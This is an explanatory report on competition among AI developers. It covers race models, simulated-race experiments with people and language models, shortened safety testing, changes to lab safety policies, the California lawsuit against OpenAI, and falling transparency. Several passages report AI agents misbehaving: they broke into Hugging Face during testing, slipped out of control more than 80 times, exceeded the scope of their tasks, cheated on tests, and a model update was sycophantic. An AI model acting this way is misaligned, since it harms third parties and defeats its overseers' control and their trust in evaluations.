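A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all three, but a laboratory that speeds up counts only its own third of the damage it risks. Speeding up also takes away some of the others' chance of winning the prize. As a result, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they decided together. Competition for the prize accounts for most of this difference.

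The figures are less precise than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the value of a head start until three laboratories chose to race at exactly that speed. The common limit is also extreme because it nearly halts research, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%. The period still ends within six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The comparisons between rows are more useful than any single row, but they also depend on the scenario.

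If a safety rule of the kind that evaluators check made every laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk in the three-way race would fall from 75% to 54%. It wouldn't fall further because the laboratories would respond by moving computing power from customers to research and going faster. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

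According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think one company could help by slowing down alone, because rivals would respond to a believable commitment by slowing down too. Gan is less sure, because in his model rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. The prize has to be more than three times as large with three laboratories, and more than eight times as large with four. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up.

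### Can rivals slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange at the start of one of two papers on when such restraint could last without a government to enforce it.

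*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the more optimistic of the two, models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances by itself at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. Otherwise there is no danger. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

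Pacing here means developing at speed *g*, so that safety keeps up. Whether it can last depends on how the danger of racing compares with two quantities:

- If both firms race instead of pacing, both see their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the danger is smaller than this, racing pays even if everybody does it, and no arrangement to pace can hold.
- If a firm's rival is going to race whatever happens, the firm's own extra growth from racing is (1 − *g*)*α*, which is larger. When the danger exceeds even this, a leader would slow down for a while on its own, and a permanent race is no longer stable.

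When the danger lies between the two, each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this range is 0.5 to 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the danger is 0.9. If the firms start level, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each and racing together is worth 0.34. But a leader that slows down when its rival never does ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Both firms may therefore race even when both would prefer to pace.

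Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, which is slightly reassuring. But the firms in this model count only their own lost profits, not the harm to others, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would not accept. If executives thought the risk was small, they would also behave as if racing were the only stable outcome, even if they were wrong about the risk.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases the result. A firm can then secretly speed up and build a lead that its rival notices too late to take back. In most of the middle zone, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before a rival sees the firm's progress is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators who reported on internal progress could shorten this delay.

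This is almost the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. Their teams choose a level of safety only once, so knowledge can change only how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch and respond to each other, so a firm can use what it knows to make its own restraint depend on the other's. Real developers make new decisions with every model, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setup, but a race decided by one final training run would be more like Armstrong's.

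*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the more pessimistic paper, assumes that a firm that stops development can't start again. In its model, competition pushes the technology further than it would otherwise go, even if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. With one set of illustrative values, both firms stop at a technology level of 1.0 if they always split the market evenly. If the firm that is ahead gets a larger share, it never stops before about 1.9 and may continue to 3.5.

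If news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Until its rival hears the news, a firm that stops falls behind and the danger continues, so there may be no good time to stop first. The firms may also never stop if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who would never stop. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster news can do harm before it does good, because it gives each firm more reason to wait for the other to stop first. If both wait, they lose the early stop they could have had.

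Some developers already publish a good deal about their models, and Gan considers what would happen if all of them published every research finding immediately. No developer could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed, and developers would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. He calls this an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

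### What the modellers take for granted

All of these models assume, without testing it, that precautions slow a developer down. They leave out the possibility that competition could make a company take more care, for example if careful testing made its products more reliable and won customers. The models are better at showing how much competitive pressure worsens the conflict between safety and speed than at showing that the conflict exists.

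Slowing down is also useful only if safety research advances in the meantime. In Gan's model, each extra month lets safety researchers learn more, which makes every later system less dangerous. If he removes this learning, delay only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and racing laboratories would not slow down, nor would a common rule require them to. Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that safety knowledge grows at the same speed whatever the firms do. If much of safety research depends on studying the newest models, this assumption would overstate the benefit of slowing down.

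The danger also depends heavily on how much of an advantage comes from being first. When Gan halved the value of a head start, the chance of catastrophe in the three-way race fell from 75% to 49%, while doubling the original value raised it to 81%. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. If the second-best AI model keeps selling, as it does now, the pressure to take less care should be weaker than in a contest for lasting power, though decision-makers may not see it that way.

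### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the part of rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

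The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The risk was proportional to the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a race of average length (nine rounds), these rules give the following expected earnings, shown beside what people did:

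| Maximum risk of a setback | Each player's earnings if both always play Safe | Each player's earnings if both always play Unsafe | Share of Unsafe moves people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the lowest risk, the players' interests hardly conflict, because both earn slightly more by racing flat out. At the highest, racing flat out ruins them both, yet people still made more than half of their moves Unsafe. Temptation probably explains part of this. Against an opponent who plays Safe nine times, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10% risk of a setback even under the harshest rule. That raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

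People did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would. A player's taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe moves either. The difference between the 10% group and the others is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

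After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in one analysis, and 1.8 times as high in a more detailed one that looked at players who had just played Safe. This association may not reflect direct copying, since both players' moves depend on everything that has happened in the race so far.

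The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 34% higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first-round move out of the analysis. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of playing Unsafe again were lower the further behind they were. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

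The experiment also can't show that competition makes people careless, because everyone in it had a competitor. Showing that would require a comparison group that isn't told of a rival, as in Hill and Stein's survey experiment. An Unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, whereas in the models the problem comes largely from danger that a developer imposes on others. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to worry about an AI race.

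Companies differ from these players in other ways that could shift the result in either direction. A company answers to investors and regulators and has a reputation to lose. How much care it takes also depends on many smaller decisions, such as whether to extend a round of testing or launch on the planned date, and rarely on a single choice between safe and unsafe development. Different people may make those decisions.

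The most important difference may be that, after each round, the players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. An AI developer can see when a rival releases a model, but usually has to guess how carefully the rival tested it. If companies copy each other as the players seemed to, a developer that assumes the worst about its rivals will take less care than one that can see them being careful. Outside scrutiny might then help by showing developers when their rivals are being careful, but the experiment didn't test this because the players always had full information.

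### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game. The people in the earlier experiment had chosen Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it in 17%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano in 54%. The three Gemini models, from Google, ranged from 73% to 83%.

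Players with similar averages still played differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of moves, people produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Both Claude models nearly always followed one of two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe. Adding a third, fourth or fifth player had no consistent effect on the models tested in larger races. This result doesn't support the prediction that more competitors bring more risk, but it is only weak evidence against it because the tests were small and exploratory.

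It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same check for the seven models in the main comparison, which are larger or newer and may well do better.

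The wording of the task also changed how the small model played. Under the same rules, it never chose Unsafe when the story was about a technology race, but did so in up to a third of its moves when the story was different. When the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the effect of the story depended on which letter stood for which move. The people in the earlier experiment saw "SAFE" and "UNSAFE" in every round, so some of them may have been responding to the labels as well as to the race.

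## Has competition shortened safety testing in practice?

OpenAI spent far less time testing some of its models in 2025 than it had spent on GPT-4, according to people who knew the work, and outside testers made similar complaints about American developers in 2026. It is harder to show that competition was the reason. Developers rarely publish how long they tested a model, so the evidence is mostly leaks, policy documents, resignations and lawsuits. Some of it shows that a developer hurried but not why. In other cases a developer names its rivals as the reason for weakening a promise, but nobody has shown that it then tested less.

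### From six months to a few days

The most specific figures come from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's new models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had days for the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The sources said OpenAI had shortened testing to release models faster and keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

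This is some of the better evidence that competition cut testing time, because people close to the work named competition as the cause. But they were anonymous, and some may have been guessing at why executives set the schedule they did.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4's testers presumably had to invent many of their methods, whereas o3's could reuse tests from similar earlier models. But some dangers take a long time to find. According to one source cited by Windows Central, GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have missed them unless the methods had become much faster.

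OpenAI replied that they had, thanks to automation. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, which allows for quick testing. Every new frontier model goes through automated tests, each with a warning threshold set in advance. If the model stays below those thresholds, an internal Safety Advisory Group can decide that it needs no further tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, follows if the group asks for it.

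A few days of testing may be enough if the automated tests are good. But these tests measure only stand-ins for a dangerous ability, so a dangerous model could pass a badly chosen test before any expert had looked at it closely.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needed faster tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This explains how OpenAI could release models more often, but not its decision to do so, which the Financial Times' sources attributed to competition.

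Automation also doesn't resolve two of the complaints in the newspaper's report. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by giving models extra training on specialised data, which shows roughly what a determined attacker could get out of them. According to the report, it had done this only with older and weaker models. The other complaint was that OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, or unfinished version, and released a later one. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the two versions were nearly identical.

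Anthropic's policy originally required a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed its teams towards frequent tests at the expense of comprehensive ones, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Testing less often therefore isn't necessarily careless, and the number of days a developer spends testing each model is only a rough measure of care.

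Windows Central cited an earlier report that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, leaving its safety team little time for testing, and sent out invitations to the launch party before the team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. If the report is accurate, OpenAI set the launch date before it knew whether the model was safe, but the account doesn't establish that it chose the date because of a rival's plans.

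### Late and missing safety reports

In March 2025, Google announced Gemini 2.5, which it called its most intelligent model, but it did not publish the results of its safety tests until weeks after releasing the Pro version. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* criticised both companies, which had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports "for all new significant model public releases". Google may not have broken its promise, because the wording arguably set no deadline.

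A missing report is weak evidence that a company skipped tests. Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. But for several weeks, while people were already using the model, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had, and outside experts could not catch a mistake in the tests before it mattered.

CNBC spoke with more than a dozen AI professionals in the spring of 2025 and heard that employees faced ever tighter schedules and felt they must not fall behind. In a February memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told the company's AI staff to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products". These accounts make haste a plausible explanation for the late Gemini report, but they describe the mood in the industry, not why that report was late. The link between competition and GPT-4.1's missing system card is weaker still.

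In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. The company's formal tests missed the problem. Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt "off", CNBC reported, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". More testing time wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake, because the testers raised their concerns before the release and the company gave them too little weight. Pressure to launch could have that effect without shortening the tests, but OpenAI's admission doesn't establish that it did in this case.

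### What outside testers had in 2026

By July 2026, some outside testers had far less time than before to study models ahead of release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited the number of requests. They quickly hit this limit and couldn't finish large evaluations before the launch.

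Less time and a cap on requests multiply each other's effects. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb for tests without a failure, an evaluator who can make 500 runs a day could use three clean weeks to show that a model fails in less than about 0.03% of cases. Three clean days would only show that it fails in less than 0.2%, which is seven times as high. (The 500 is invented, but the ratio is the same for any daily cap.)

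The testers' complaints suggest that the problem had spread beyond the OpenAI models of 2025, although Axios named neither the models nor the companies and gave no exact figures. Axios linked the short deadlines to the companies' race to market. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to evaluators' dependence on developers. Developers let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". The two explanations are compatible, because a developer in a hurry can set a short deadline when nothing obliges it to allow more time.

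Other obstacles have little to do with competition between developers. Models now cheat on tests more often, and good tests have become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said he would have to buy information about undisclosed software flaws to build a harder cybersecurity test responsibly. Information about each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it.

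Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that testing just before release now comes too late for some of the worst dangers, because a capable model could do harm during training or internal tests. He made this argument just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, a developer could restore the lost weeks of pre-release testing and still fail to examine the most dangerous period.

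### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Written policies are better evidence of motive than leaks because developers give their own reasons in them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where a competitor releases a model with dangerous capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it says "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The dangerous capabilities are those that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

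OpenAI set three conditions: it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". It explained that its own safeguards would remove less risk if a rival's model had none. For example, a refusal from OpenAI's model would protect fewer people if a criminal could get the same help from the rival's.

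This reasoning is sound for one company, but it works badly if several adopt it. Each would need to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, which would in effect set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once several dangerous models are available, each company can argue that one more adds little. OpenAI foresaw the problem and wrote that it would stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared.

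OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outpaced its ability to follow "the necessary safety procedures". Its new policy separates the safety measures it will take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry, about which it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

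The document gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

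An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead in highly capable models | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
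| A competitor has adopted a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the July 2026 version kept, contains no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak protections. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise takes fewer precautions as its nearest rival catches up. Anthropic's promise for a scenario where it leads would be hard to invoke now, judging by released models, because its best one roughly tied with OpenAI's in November 2026.

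This is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic published its reason for the change. But it doesn't show that Anthropic shortened any test, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The same document also added a requirement to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Competition may not have been the only reason either. In May 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety efforts, told Transformer that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security AGI would require by 2026, when its chief executive expected AGI to arrive. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, predicted in the same article that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, because they wouldn't have time to prepare. Anthropic openly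 changed its policy instead of breaking it, but a company that expects to miss its own standard has a reason to drop it even without rivals, and citing competition looks better than admitting it expected to fail.

Both policies depend on knowing how careful rivals are. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor lacks safeguards before lowering its own. Anthropic has to match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence that they are good, and it admits that "in many cases, we will not have enough information". Its promise to match them may never take effect if careful rivals keep their precautions secret.

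### Testimony from inside the companies

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in 2026 that he was leaving the company over what he saw as a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon but believed the company was "trying its best". OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

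These three people spoke under their own names, unlike the Financial Times' sources, and two of them criticised companies they still worked for. Coxon also blamed the race directly. But all three were talking about how fast AI is advancing compared with the means of controlling it, and none described a test that a developer had cut short or skipped. Their statements are better evidence that developers are moving too fast than that competition has shortened safety testing.

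David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw them for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years at the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If he did this work the whole time, that is about one launch every three and a half months. He resigned in the autumn and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary, as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported.

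Robinson mainly blamed the company's culture. OpenAI practises "iterative deployment": releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that it comes from people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought it nearly impossible to change the culture from inside because everything moved so fast. If he is right, OpenAI might be careless even without rivals, although a market that rewards speed presumably also rewards confident people who move quickly.

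OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and catching problems earlier in training. It also said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

In November, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, and some wanted training to stop altogether, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Inc. Russia's summary of the same report added that researchers worried about how competition affected release decisions. These fears concern what executives might do, so they are poor evidence of whether competition had already shortened testing.

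### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that the company developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta said the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

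TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports the allegation most important to the question of haste. The state claims that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security measures couldn't reliably contain them. By this account, the company did run its tests, but it ran dangerous ones before it had built a safe place for them.

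Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the figure comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court had ruled on any of the claims when the article was published.

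Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. If every laboratory does have the problem, OpenAI's culture can't fully explain it. Competition could be the shared cause, but it could also be that nobody yet knows how to contain such models, however long they spend trying.

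In his statement, Bonta blames growth and speed and doesn't mention rivals. In a separate complaint filed in June, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs attributes a list of harms to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". That phrase is a plaintiff's accusation, and the case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially minors, so the complaint adds little evidence about testing.

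The California case could eventually show whether anyone cut a test short to beat a competitor, if a court orders OpenAI to hand over its internal schedules and messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

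### Developers that slowed down anyway

Developers have sometimes accepted delays even though their rivals were close. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, presumably giving up some sales. According to Business Today, it also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. A spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

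These decisions suggest that competition doesn't override everything else, but Anthropic gave up less than it would have by stopping entirely. A company that restricts a model can still announce it, sell it to selected customers and use it for its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson also acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The delay in pretraining is better evidence of restraint because it delayed the model itself. But better security may protect a company's secrets from its competitors, so the delay may have served Anthropic's commercial interests too.

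OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, on the company's latest models. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily halted training of some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more work to meet the company's safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. A headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, apparently about the same model, said OpenAI wouldn't release it because it had gone beyond the scope of its tasks.

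The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence against the view that competition simply makes developers rush. OpenAI held back a product it could have sold, at a time when Anthropic was at least as far ahead. OpenAI's loss was limited, though, because it had the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November 17. The pause in training is weaker evidence because it followed a public accident, when a second break-in might have hurt the company more than losing a few weeks. Inc. Russia points out that the properties of unreleased models remain secret, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models held back by OpenAI and Anthropic were, or whether the delays were long enough to make them safe.

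## Why do developers keep their work from outsiders?

According to CNBC, researchers at Meta, Google and OpenAI used to publish their breakthroughs in papers that anyone, including rivals, could read. The leading companies now withhold most of what a competitor would want to know. They usually cite safety as one reason, but outsiders find it hard to judge how much of the secrecy is due to safety.

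### From publication to secrecy

OpenAI has changed the most. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world, collaborate freely with other institutions and encourage its researchers to publish their work. Fortune (2015) read this as a reaction to corporate laboratories, which often shared their research but ultimately served commercial interests.

OpenAI's founders didn't expect to share everything for ever. In an early email to Elon Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a motive to pick emails that favoured it. VentureBeat quoted another part of the email, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment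 purposes". Openness was partly a way to compete, because it helped a new laboratory attract researchers.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce fake news, spam or abuse on a large scale. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

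OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger ones to partners in AI and security research. It released all four sizes within nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse during that period. OpenAI had named a specific harm and let outsiders study it, and it lifted the restriction when little of that harm appeared.

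OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes exam results, such as a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and a long system card. But OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, how the company assembled the data, and the training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it set no date for publishing them.

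Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping work from outsiders, in an interview that downes.ca reproduces. A month later, an interviewer at Stanford asked him whether safety or money had driven the company to close its models. He answered that AI was still "in the competitive phase" because the models weren't yet capable enough for safety to decide the matter, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said of the original policy of openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," as Fortune (2023) reported.

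This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but it dates from 2023. Sutskever also predicted that safety would become the main reason for secrecy as models improved, and they have since improved greatly. Even an open-weight model can now build working attacks on a web browser. A developer that cites misuse today has a much stronger case than OpenAI had with GPT-4, though it still has a commercial motive.

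In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and authors often had to convince several members of staff that a paper deserved publication. According to the summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the aim was to keep a competitive edge. DeepMind also blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these contained sensitive details about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

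Leads at the frontier last less than four months, so by the time a paper appears after a six-month embargo, the model that first used its idea will probably have lost any lead it had.

Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built both GPT-2 and GPT-4 on it. By publishing it, Google gave its most dangerous competitor a foundation, which is a good commercial argument for DeepMind's new rules on publishing. But if Google had applied such rules in 2017, the whole field would have advanced more slowly.

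Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), DeepMind's contracts keep some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured this secrecy by scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earned a point for each item it adequately disclosed, such as the computing power used in the final training run or the outside groups that had tested the model for risks. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

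The fall in the average score is less dramatic than it looks. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored badly. Without these four companies, the average would be about 49.

Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, which did well overall, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies described the stages of training, and fewer cooperated with the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the share of companies that agreed to submit a report at 30%, down from 74% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that transparency declined in 2025.

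These are the scores of the main competitors, with IBM for comparison:

| Developer | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Points earned on computing power | Points earned on risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Up | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 11% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 22% | 20% |
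| Alibaba | 26 | New | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | New | 11% | 0% |

The scores describe each company's main model as of May 2025, so they are a year and a half old. They also partly measure the effort each company put into reporting, because companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The researchers had to write the first drafts for Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI.

Developers that release their models' weights aren't necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download the models that Wan and colleagues scored for transparency, yet all three companies ranked in the bottom half.

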